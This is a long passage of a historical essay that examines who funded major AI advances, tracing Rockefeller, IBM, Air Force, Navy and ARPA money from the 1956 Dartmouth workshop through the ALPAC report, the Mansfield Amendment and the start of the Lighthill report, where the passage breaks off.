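# Who funded the major advances in AI, from 1956 to the transformer

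## The claim that private money built AI, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that builds systems to do what people use intelligence for, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Since then, armed forces, civilian science agencies, foundations, universities and companies have all paid for AI research, and their shares of the funding have changed a great deal over time. Today's chatbots descend from a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

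Because companies now build the most capable systems, some senior officials have described AI as a private creation, unlike nuclear power, spaceflight and the internet. Research bodies answer that public money created the field. The disagreement matters for policy because both sides draw conclusions about government leverage, meaning the ability to change what developers build, how fast, or on what terms, against the developers' wishes.

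### The two claims

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in a speech at the National Defense University in October 2024 that "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government", and he thought this made the government's task harder. He said public research, funding and procurement had produced many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years, such as nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. He also acknowledged that the Defense Department and other agencies had funded "a large share of AI work in the 20th century". He credited the private sector with "much of the last decade of progress", or progress since about 2014.

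Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the same White House, went further. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he called AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come "almost exclusively" from the private sector. He added that private firms may have done the work on nuclear weapons and space, but the government paid for it. The test of his claim is therefore who paid for AI research, regardless of who employed the engineers. Buchanan also mentioned defense and intelligence officials who reply that they funded a lot of AI research in the 1980s. He set that reply aside because his concern was how quickly their agencies could start using new commercial models. His contrast matters in Washington, where comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons have become "ubiquitous in government rhetoric", according to *The Manhattan Project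 Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

The rival claim, that public money built AI, is older. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that federal money had made up roughly 70 percent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. The council accepted that the concept of AI began in the private sector. But it argued that the field's growth depended largely on public investment, because firms that started AI programs in the 1960s scaled them back once they saw that commercial uses were many years away. In *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of academic computer science in the United States, credits research it has funded since the 1960s with laying the foundation for products that include ChatGPT. *Keeping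 the Dream Alive* (Horvitz, Martonosi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) says that federal funding of basic research "sparked and sustained the modern technological revolution".

All of these writers have a stake in the answer, which doesn't make their claims false but is a reason to check them against the grants. The NSF was loosely describing its own record. It names an early-career award that supported Fei-Fei Li, whose team built the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, and Andrew Barto's work on learning by trial and error. It also cites AlphaFold2, a protein-structure program from Google DeepMind, without naming any NSF grant behind it. Horvitz and colleagues were introducing the *Special Issue* (2025) of Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine. They are open about their motive, saying the issue "took on new meaning" after layoffs and cuts at the NSF, and they call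 its articles "personal narratives". In one, Kathleen McKeown credits the NSF with making possible many of the shifts that led to today's language models. In another, David Patterson calculates the return on five government-funded projects from a single career. Sullivan was presenting a memorandum that told agencies to work more closely with AI companies.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate who leads AI now from who paid for the ideas it was built on. Companies lead now, and they outspend governments by a wide margin. Sullivan and the National Research Council hardly differ about who paid for the ideas before 2000. The remaining dispute is about the period from the 1990s to 2017, and about how much credit early funding deserves for later results.

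Knowing where the researchers worked doesn't settle the second question either. In *Connected Horizons*, Darío Gil (2024), who came from IBM and chaired the NSF's governing board, wrote of "mythologies" about who supports which parts of science. He points out that in the 1950s the federal government was the largest funder of the research and development that private businesses carried out. By 2022 businesses were paying for 37.1 percent of basic research in the United States, against the federal government's 39.6 percent. Neither fact fits the usual picture, in which government pays for basic research at universities and industry develops the results.

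### Direct, upstream and in-house funding

Suppose that in 2015 a company engineer and a professor write a program that turns spoken Dutch into English text. The company pays the engineer's salary, and a government grant pays the professor's summer salary. Both are direct funding, which is money that paid for the people or machines that did the work. The company's part is also in-house funding, because the company was paying its own employee to do research. Suppose also that a science council paid for the doctorate in which the engineer learned the method, and that the pair trained their program on recordings a defense agency had collected ten years earlier. The council and the agency supplied upstream funding, which is money for the earlier ideas, training, data or hardware that the work relied on. The company and the three public bodies could each truthfully say that they funded the program.

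Tracing upstream funding has no natural stopping point. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943, so by a loose enough standard it funded every computer program since. An upstream claim is convincing only when its author can name the method, dataset, machine or trained person that the later work used, and show that the work depended on it.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and the transformer

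Symbolic AI dominated the field's first decades. In this approach, programmers write down facts and rules as symbols, and the program reasons by applying the rules. Its best-known commercial form is the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists in a narrow field. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, helped physicians diagnose blood infections. It kept its rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so others could reuse that part with new rules. However, expert systems were brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete.

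A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from examples, without anyone writing rules. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Training starts from poor weights and improves them, usually by backpropagation, which works backward from the network's error E to find how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, so w becomes w − η · ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over millions of examples takes a lot of data and compute (processing power), so the history of who paid for neural networks is partly a history of who paid for datasets and chips.

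The transformer is a neural network for sequences such as sentences. Most earlier networks for language worked through a sentence one word at a time. A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every word, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies each word's query by the keys of the words around it, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the scores into weights. In training, the comparisons for all the words can run at the same time, which suits chips built for parallel arithmetic and lets developers train on far more text. Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017, and different funders had paid for them.

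### Which advances count

A writer can support almost any conclusion about who funded AI by choosing which advances to count. The National Research Council's chapter on AI has long passages on expert systems and speech recognition but no section on neural networks. That fairly reflected American AI in 1999, but a list drawn from it would trace the funding of programs that today's leading systems hardly use. A list made by a neural network researcher today would give too much weight to neural networks.

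The advances below meet two conditions: later work depended on them, and historians of different schools name them. The first condition excludes some famous events. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but little later research built on it. The second condition is a weaker test for the years after 2010, because professional historians have written little about them and most accounts come from researchers.

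| Date | Advance | What later work took from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | The field's name and founding group |
| 1956 | Logic Theorist | Search guided by rules of thumb |
| 1958 | Perceptron | A neural network that learns from examples |
| 1958 | LISP | The main programming language of symbolic AI |
| 1959 | Samuel's checkers program | Improvement through play |
| 1965–1980 | DENDRAL and MYCIN | Expert systems |
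| 1966–1972 | Shakey the robot | Automated planning |
| Mid-1970s | Statistical speech recognition | Probabilities in place of hand-written rules |
| 1982–1985 | Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines | Networks that store and model patterns |
| 1983–1988 | Reinforcement learning | Learning from rewards |
| 1986 | Backpropagation in its widely adopted form | The standard training method |
| 1989 | Convolutional networks | Image recognition |
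| 1990 | Statistical machine translation | Translation learned from paired texts |
| 1997 | Long short-term memory | Networks that keep information over long sequences |
| 2003 | Neural language model | Word prediction by a neural network |
| 2006 | Deep belief networks | Renewed interest in networks with many layers |
| 2009 | ImageNet | A large shared test for vision |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Proof that deep networks on graphics chips win |
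| 2013 | Word2vec | Cheap numerical representations of words |
| 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence models and attention | The transformer's immediate ancestors |
| 2017 | Transformer | The basis of large language models |

### Budgets, acknowledgements and archives

Only budgets show the scale of funding, but their totals depend on what an agency chose to call AI. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research in 1984 was $56.6 million without the Strategic Computing Program, a large Defense Department effort, and $105.6 million with it. Applied research made up 22 percent of the first total and 58 percent of the second. The council itself called such budget categories "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence". AI funding can also be hard to identify, as when the department's research agency put much of its AI money inside broader computing programs. Company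 figures are worse, because the council's series for industry research covers makers of computers and office equipment but leaves out communications firms. That probably excludes the telephone company AT&T and its Bell Laboratories, which did a good deal of early speech research. The series also relies on estimates for several years.

Acknowledgements, the lines in which authors thank their funders, tie money to a particular piece of work but don't show how much was given. A listed grant may have paid for the whole project or for one student's summer. Counting acknowledgements also biases the results toward governments, because companies fund their employees' research through salaries, which the employees seldom acknowledge. The only trace of that funding is the address under the author's name. The National Research Council found that more than half of the papers cited in computing patent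 applications acknowledged government funding. That is good evidence of public involvement, but it doesn't show how public and private funders split the cost of those papers.

Few historians of AI have used the archived letters, proposals and internal reviews that show what a funder wanted and what it refused to pay for. The council drew its AI chapter largely from published accounts and interviews with leaders of the main research centers, and acknowledged taking little from the files of funding agencies. The historian Thomas Haigh adds in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that historians have concentrated on a few elite laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs. Readers can therefore mistake a memoir of lean years at one of these laboratories for the history of the whole field.

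Even a full file needs careful reading, since applicants and program managers write to persuade. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the Defense Department's main computing research office in the early 1960s, justified AI as a key to military command and control, while the researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Haigh cites Yarden Katz, who sees AI as having steadily served militarism throughout its history. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. If Haigh is right, the military had less control over the field than one would expect from the amount it spent.

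### Who paid, and what would have happened otherwise

Even complete records showing that one agency paid for all the work behind an advance would not prove that the advance needed that agency. The National Research Council concedes that history can show the influence of federal funding but "cannot suggest what directions might have been taken without federal support". Another funder might have paid for the work, or another researcher might have had the idea, as happened with backpropagation, which several people worked out independently before it caught on in 1986. Likewise, the fact that Google privately funded the work on the transformer does not prove that a university group would have missed it.

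Some evidence still suggests that public funding affected when advances arrived. IBM researchers invented the relational database, now a standard way of storing business records, but the company was slow to sell it because it competed with IBM's existing products. NSF-funded work at Berkeley then developed the idea to the point where start-ups, and eventually IBM, brought it to market. IBM had the money to pursue the idea but a reason not to, so the public grant probably did change the timing. Companies' retreat from AI in the 1960s suggests the same about symbolic AI, at least for that decade.

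Another test is to look at what happens after a funder withdraws. If the work continues with other funding, the funder was replaceable by then, though perhaps not at the start. If the work stops, the money probably mattered. This test can mislead, because funders tend to leave projects that already disappoint them, and some of those projects would have stopped anyway.

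## 1955 to 1970: a foundation grant, company laboratories and ARPA

Private money paid for a larger share of AI research in the field's first year than in any of the next fourteen. A foundation and two companies paid for most of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Ten years later, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department had founded in 1958, was funding most AI research in the United States. IBM, which had seemed a likely place for such research, had largely lost interest.

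### The Dartmouth workshop

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had the idea for the workshop but needed help from industry to get funding for it. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the most important help came from Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician behind information theory. Shannon had published two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950, and in 1953 he arranged for McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, to work with him at Bell. He had also co-written a book with Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation official McCarthy approached in 1955. The council believes that McCarthy would not have had the foundation's attention without Shannon.

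McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for $13,500 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Hertog (2026), writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000, evidently rounding up. More than half of the money, $7,200, would pay six salaries of $1,200 each. Another $1,400 was for two graduate students and $2,400 for travel and rent. All the items listed in the proposal add up to only $13,000, so one of its figures is probably wrong. The proposers left out salaries for people from Bell and IBM because they expected those companies to pay them.

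Weaver was cautious and left the decision to Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research. In November 1955 Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he told McCarthy that the field was still hard to grasp and called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". About 20 people attended over eight weeks in the summer of 1956, some for only a few hours.

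The foundation's grant went mainly to the academics. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation supported their own researchers. The Air Force had set up RAND as a think tank, so some military money probably reached Dartmouth, although the National Research Council credits the workshop to philanthropy and industry alone. The companies' share could have been substantial. At the proposal's rate, three company researchers staying all summer would have cost $3,600, or nearly half the grant.

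All these sums were tiny compared with federal spending on computing, which the National Research Council puts at $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, at least 2,000 times what Morison offered. The Rockefeller Foundation had earlier paid for a giant mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and for Norbert Wiener's research on feedback in machines and living things. It went no further into computing after Dartmouth, as the armed forces and companies took over the funding. Its grant paid for the summer of discussion that gave the field its name, but other funders paid for the first working programs.

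### Samuel's checkers program and IBM's retreat

The fourth proposer, Nathaniel Rochester, managed information research at IBM and had helped design the IBM 701, the company's first commercial computer. After the workshop, IBM welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories. The company then "looked like a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously", in a phrase the National Research Council quotes.

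IBM's best-known AI researcher was Arthur Samuel, an engineer who taught a computer to play checkers. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, where each f measured a feature of the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each w set how much that feature counted. The program then compared its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It could do this while playing against another version of itself, so it improved without anyone telling it which moves were good. Samuel published the method in 1959.

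IBM paid Samuel's salary and supplied the machines, so the program is one of the period's clearest cases of in-house funding. But defense orders had helped to pay for the machines. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh notes that IBM sold the 701, on which Samuel's early versions ran, almost entirely to government agencies and defense contractors. During the 1950s the company also took in more money from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defense network, than from its standard computers. The government therefore funded Samuel's work indirectly, as the main customer for the computer he needed, but IBM alone decided whether its engineers spent their time on checkers.

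Around 1960 IBM decided against doing much more work on AI. An internal report strongly opposed broad support for the field, and although work on checkers and chess continued, the company became less interested. The National Research Council doesn't give IBM's reasons, but it says that commercial uses looked a long way off to companies in these years, and this was probably true of IBM too. By 1969 Samuel was a senior research associate at Stanford. That June, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA to keep funding their work.

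### The Air Force, the Navy and the first programs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth to report on the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. Because trying every possible chain of deductions would have taken far too long, the program worked backward from the statement it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the statement followed. If it found none, it looked for a simpler statement that would imply the first, and tried to prove that. Rules of thumb guided the search, which made the program quick but meant it could miss a proof.

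The Air Force paid for almost all of this through RAND, according to the National Research Council. Newell worked at RAND, and Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, had been a consultant there since 1951. J.C. Shaw, a RAND programmer, fit the program into the small memory of the Johnniac, a computer the Air Force had also paid for. The program therefore did not depend on the Rockefeller grant.

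Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, first ran in 1957. It kept its method of reasoning separate from the subject it was reasoning about. A user described a starting point, a goal and the allowed steps. The program found a difference between its current position and the goal, then picked a step that would reduce the difference. If that step wasn't possible yet, making it possible became the new goal. Someone planning a trip to a distant city reasons in a similar way. They need a plane to cover the distance, an airport to board the plane and a taxi to reach the airport. Newell and Simon intended this likeness because they wanted to explain how people think.

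The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's science funder, paid for most of this work until the early 1960s. But the research questions came from Carnegie's business school, which Simon had helped to found. The school also had large grants from the Ford Foundation, and its faculty wanted to make the study of management decisions scientific. Newell later stressed that his work with Simon reflected the school's agenda.

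McCarthy's programming language LISP came out of an AI project that he and Minsky started at MIT in 1957 or 1958 (the National Research Council gives both years). Jerome Wiesner, who directed the university's military-funded electronics laboratory, verbally agreed to give them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In return, they would supervise some of the six mathematics students the laboratory had agreed to support.

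Most programmers at the time used computers for arithmetic. LISP worked on lists, which can hold a formula, a sentence or a plan as easily as a row of numbers. LISP programs are themselves lists, so one program can inspect or rewrite another. The language also managed memory automatically, as Java and many other later languages did. IBM had a small part in LISP too, since Rochester helped McCarthy with it as a visiting professor at MIT in 1958 and 1959.

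Researchers had few civilian sources of money. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s, Haigh writes, and the NSF paid for computing facilities but made few grants for computing research. The Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network. The AI groups at RAND, Carnegie and MIT stayed small until ARPA started funding them.

### How ARPA's computing office spent its money

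ARPA got into computing partly to solve an administrative problem. In a history that ARPA commissioned in 1975, Richard J. Barber Associates trace the program to a large computer that the Air Force had ordered as a backup for SAGE and then found it didn't need. At the same time, the System Development Corporation, an Air Force software contractor that grew out of a RAND laboratory Newell helped create, was running short of work. In June 1961 Pentagon officials gave ARPA the computer and a contract with the company for "command and control research", the study of how commanders get information and give orders. The first plans included detailed war games.

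Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, hired J.C.R. Licklider to take over the program in October 1962 and mostly left him alone. Licklider's office became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). He was a specialist in the psychology of hearing and had worked on SAGE. He believed people would think and decide much better if they could work with a computer directly, typing a question and getting an answer at once. Most computer centers made them hand in a job and wait their turn.

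Licklider moved the money toward universities. He asked around to find out where the best people were, which he later called "a little amateur sociometry". He aimed for three or four big contracts and a lot of little ones. By the time he left in 1964, the System Development Corporation's contract had shrunk from nearly $6 million to about a third of that, while the whole program had more than doubled.

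| Fiscal year | IPTO and its predecessor | All of ARPA | IPTO's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $5.8 million | $251 million | 2% |
| 1963 | $9 million | $255 million | 4% |
| 1964 | $13 million | $283 million | 5% |
| 1965 | $14 million | $276 million | 5% |
| 1966 (requested) | $19 million | $277 million | 7% |
| Typical year in the 1970s | $30 million | $200 million | 15% |

The figures come from ARPA's consultants and cover all of the office's computing research, of which AI was only a part. In 1963 and 1964 ARPA spent about $125 million a year on missile defense, roughly 10 to 14 times as much as on computing.

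According to Haigh, ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review and didn't ask them to commit to specific results. Its small staff helps explain this. Only about fifty people managed projects, each responsible for perhaps $4 million to $5 million of research a year, and the armed services handled the contracts. Managers could act quickly on ideas they liked. In October 1965 Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois sent ARPA an unsolicited proposal for a computer that would work on many parts of a calculation at once. ARPA had a plan for it eight days later and signed the order within another week. By early 1967 it expected the machine to cost $21 million.

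Informality also meant that the funder and the researchers were often close. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and he gave MIT his largest university contract. He later went back to MIT to run the project the contract funded, then returned to ARPA for a second term.

*DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997) describes a more disciplined office. (ARPA became DARPA in 1972.) Norberg agrees that approvals were fast and that managers had unusual freedom, but he writes that they designed and monitored the projects themselves, and that the programs had specific objectives rather than supporting computing in general. His best examples are time-sharing and computer networks, where IPTO's staff knew what they wanted. AI research was usually part of these larger programs, and its researchers were freer to choose their own problems.

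Project MAC at MIT is the clearest case. The National Research Council puts its budget at $2.3 million a year and says that roughly a third went to AI, with few specific objectives. That third is about $770,000 a year, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. ARPA's consultants put the whole project at about $3 million, which would make AI's share about $1 million.

Most of the rest went into time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. MIT's first system served dozens of people at once on a modified IBM machine. When Project MAC ordered a more powerful system in 1964, it chose General Electric over IBM. IBM then designed its own time-sharing equipment and sold it to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Ivan Sutherland, who had succeeded Licklider, told ARPA's director it was "not clear" that IBM's management had thought these ideas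 important before it lost the contract. Sutherland had an obvious interest in believing this. But the consultants found that people outside ARPA also credited the agency with pushing IBM and the rest of the industry toward time-sharing. If they were right, the government gained real influence over the largest computer company in the world by paying for a competitor's system.

### MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and SRI

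ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and Haigh writes that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. At MIT, ARPA paid for work on language, vision, robotics, theorem proving and chess. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* describes Mac Hack VI, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at Project MAC and that beat a ranked player in a tournament.

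Sorting papers from this period by the contract numbers in their acknowledgements would give the Navy too much credit, because some ARPA money came through Navy contracts. For example, Minsky and Papert (1970) state in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that ARPA sponsored their laboratory under an Office of Naval Research (ONR) contract.

The National Research Council counts Carnegie with MIT as one of ARPA's two early academic centers, but Haigh thinks Carnegie was not comparable to MIT and Stanford until the 1970s. Newell recalled in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

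McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there. In 1965 IPTO raised Stanford's allocation, which let the university upgrade its computers and start five large team projects. In a 1969 proposal, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues asked for $1,975,859 to run the laboratory for eighteen months, or about $1.3 million a year.

The Stanford request also covered DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Chemists identify a compound partly by breaking its molecules into fragments and measuring their masses. DENDRAL generated the structures that a compound's atoms could form and used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to discard the unlikely ones. It then predicted which fragments each remaining structure would produce and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measurements. Its success persuaded many researchers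 that a program needed detailed knowledge of its subject more than a clever general method, nearly the opposite of the idea behind the General Problem Solver.

DENDRAL started with civilian money from NASA. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, had a grant from the agency to study how a spacecraft might detect life on other planets, which would require identifying molecules without a chemist on board. His first account of DENDRAL was a report to NASA. He developed the program with Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had ARPA funding. NASA had a practical use in mind from the beginning, whereas ARPA supported it as AI research.

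The fourth center was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization. Charles Rosen started its AI group in 1966 to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". The group used ARPA's money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera. Shakey found its way around a set of rooms and pushed blocks. Its planning program, STRIPS, kept a list of actions, each with the conditions it required and the changes it would cause. To move a block into the next room, for instance, Shakey first had to be beside the block and know of an open doorway. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that led from the current situation to the goal, and borrowed the General Problem Solver's method of reducing the differences between the two.

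Shakey's lasting contributions were methods for planning and vision. It sounds like the most military of these projects, because a robot that gathers information in a hostile environment is a scout, but it was slow and needed a carefully arranged indoor setting.

### Whether the military steered the research

Historians disagree about how much the Pentagon got in return for its money. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that ARPA drew AI into an attempt to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology". He thought that military concerns about command and control had fundamentally shaped Licklider's idea of interactive computing. Yarden Katz argues that AI served American imperialism and capitalism as well as militarism, and he regards its changes of technique as distractions from that history. Haigh sets out both views but prefers his own view of the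 founders as boondogglers.

Edwards's account of Licklider is well supported. Licklider had worked on air defense earlier in his career, and his later comments suggest that he meant it when he justified AI as a key to command and control. He told ARPA's consultants that "you can't really do command and control" without interactive computing. But he also said that his program "really wasn't a command and control research program", and that specialists in command and control didn't share his view. Work at the office shifted from the war games toward time-sharing, graphics and programming languages, and by early 1964 the office had dropped command and control from its name. The military rationale was sincere and helped to point the office toward interactive computing, but it had much less effect on AI researchers' daily work.

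ARPA's justification for its 1966 budget shows that it expected computer research to contribute little to weapons. ARPA described the Defense Department as benefiting "largely in a secondary sense", because the research would improve commercial computers and the department, which used more than two-thirds of the federal government's computing resources, would then buy better machines. Other ARPA offices were already under pressure to show that their work had military uses, but officials accepted the value of computer research without much argument.

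The researchers also remembered few demands from their funders. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI served the military in those decades, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Minsky reportedly said that Defense Department money corrupted research less than Commerce or Education Department money would have. McCarthy, whose parents had raised him as a communist, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s while ARPA funded his laboratory.

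These recollections should be treated with caution, because both sides had reasons to remember the relationship this way. By about 1970 the Vietnam War had made Pentagon money embarrassing on many campuses. Minsky's group worked behind locked doors and barricades because of antiwar protesters, and at Illinois Slotnick's team defended its ARPA contract as a necessary evil. ARPA's officials were proud of not putting pressure on scientists. ARPA's consultants found "immense gaps" in the agency's files for the years before 1967 and relied heavily on interviews with these officials. The 1966 budget justification is better evidence, because ARPA wrote it at the time and had good reason to mention any military uses.

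Katz's broader argument is harder to test against the funding record. The military paid for most federal research in the 1950s, so the same charge would apply to much of American physics and electronics, and AI received a small share of the money. Katz may still be right about American science as a whole, but military funding is a poor explanation for anything particular to AI.

ARPA probably influenced the field most through its choice of laboratories. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal had listed artificial neural networks alongside language and reasoning, but the founders of the laboratories at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford all came to favor symbolic AI. Large grants from IPTO gave them students and computers that few rivals could match. ARPA's managers backed people they knew and trusted, most of whom worked on symbolic AI, and nothing in the record suggests that the managers intended to favor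 one technique on military grounds.

Paying for so much of the field also gave ARPA power over AI laboratories, but it hardly used that power in the 1960s. IBM was mostly out of AI and the NSF was still a minor funder, so a laboratory that lost its ARPA money had few other sources. This became a serious problem once the Mansfield Amendment required the Pentagon to justify its research by military need.

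## 1966 to 1980: the funding cuts and what they stopped

Machine translation researchers were the first in AI to lose their federal sponsors, when American agencies withdrew most of their funding after 1966. Over the next ten years, Congress told the Pentagon to tie its research to military needs, a British research council turned against the country's leading AI laboratory, and DARPA demanded more practical results from American laboratories. The sums involved varied widely, and only machine translation came close to stopping, although many accounts describe these events as a single collapse in AI funding and interest, the first "AI winter".

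### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF had supported machine translation for about a decade, mainly so that Americans could read Soviet science. In 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a retrospective by a historian of the field.

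The machine translation systems of the day were crude. *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation* (Hutchins, 1978) describes one that the Air Force used from 1964 to 1970. The system looked up each Russian stem and ending in a large dictionary, where every entry had codes for the kinds of stems and endings that could come before and after it. It used these codes to rule out impossible readings, then printed all the remaining English equivalents. In its translation of an article on space biology, a list of plants included "onion/bow" because the Russian word *luk* means both. Another system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

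In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and concluded that nobody had done this for general scientific writing. Readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing made the output more readable but was slow and expensive. The Air Force's edited machine translations took 109 days on average and cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. It had about 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 in a typical month. The committee saw no shortage of translators for machines to fill and "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

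ALPAC asked the agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting better translations soon. Officials at the academy feared that readers would miss this recommendation, so Pierce added an estimate that four or five research centers would need $2.5 million to $3 million a year. This was more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation in an average year, so if they had followed the advice in full, they would have redirected the money and probably increased it.

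The committee counted $19.8 million in government spending on machine translation and related work. The Defense Department had supplied $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer to the true figure for American research on machine translation, because much of the Air Force's money probably went to computer equipment and some of the NSF's grants paid for other studies of language.

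The sponsors had begun to cut funding before the report came out. The Air Force's spending fell from about $2 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. The project at Georgetown University, one of the largest, received nothing after 1963, and projects at Harvard and two other universities had also ended. The report then brought most of the remaining work to an end. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, but Hutchins writes that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years.

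Researchers protested, and one of the field's most influential sponsors accused ALPAC of a "hostile and vindictive attitude". Some of the criticism was fair. The committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and Hutchins faults it for comparing the output of general systems with that of a 1954 demonstration built to handle a few chosen sentences. But some supporters of the field saw a case for the cut. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the reduction "timely" because the existing programs had largely exhausted what was then possible.

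### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans came to believe that the military had too much power over university science. In response, Senator Mike Mansfield proposed an amendment, which Congress passed in November 1969 as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*. It barred the Defense Department from spending that year's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

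At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, checked what the Pentagon had done. GAO's June 1970 report, *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, describes a confused process in which the department issued no common criteria and officials often reversed one another's decisions. Of about 6,600 projects, the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434. Only 220 of these had funding for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the $379 million available for research. The Navy, for instance, gave up a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay because most sailors didn't serve for long.

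ARPA disqualified none of its projects. It interpreted the law more broadly than the armed services did, and GAO questioned several of its decisions, including the one to keep a project worth nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists. The auditors suggested that this project fit the NSF's role better.

The National Research Council dates the legal limit to 1969, whereas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, says that Congress passed it in 1973. The statutes support 1969 and show that the strict test applied to only one year's budget. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the secretary of defense, whose own department wanted to fund the work. The same law called for the NSF to provide a larger share of the government's support for basic research. Congress added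 the looser wording to the permanent code in 1988, according to notes in the *2020 US Code* (2020), so any stricter rule from 1973 did not last.

The amendment therefore took little money directly from AI, but $8.8 million probably understates its wider effect. The Air Force would otherwise have continued to fund many of the projects it dropped, and an audit could not count proposals that researchers decided not to send. The National Research Council writes that some military support for basic research fell quickly, that several basic computer science programs moved to the NSF, and that IPTO's directors now had to justify AI by its immediate use to the armed forces. From December 1969, the Pentagon required a written statement of each project's military purpose. Although the legal test was loose, this requirement gave managers a reason to prefer projects with an obvious military purpose.

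### The Lighthill report and Michie's laboratory

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. In his 1973 report, he supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed the more ambitious research meant to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence, and he was especially harsh about robotics. He thought AI's successes had come from methods in older disciplines.

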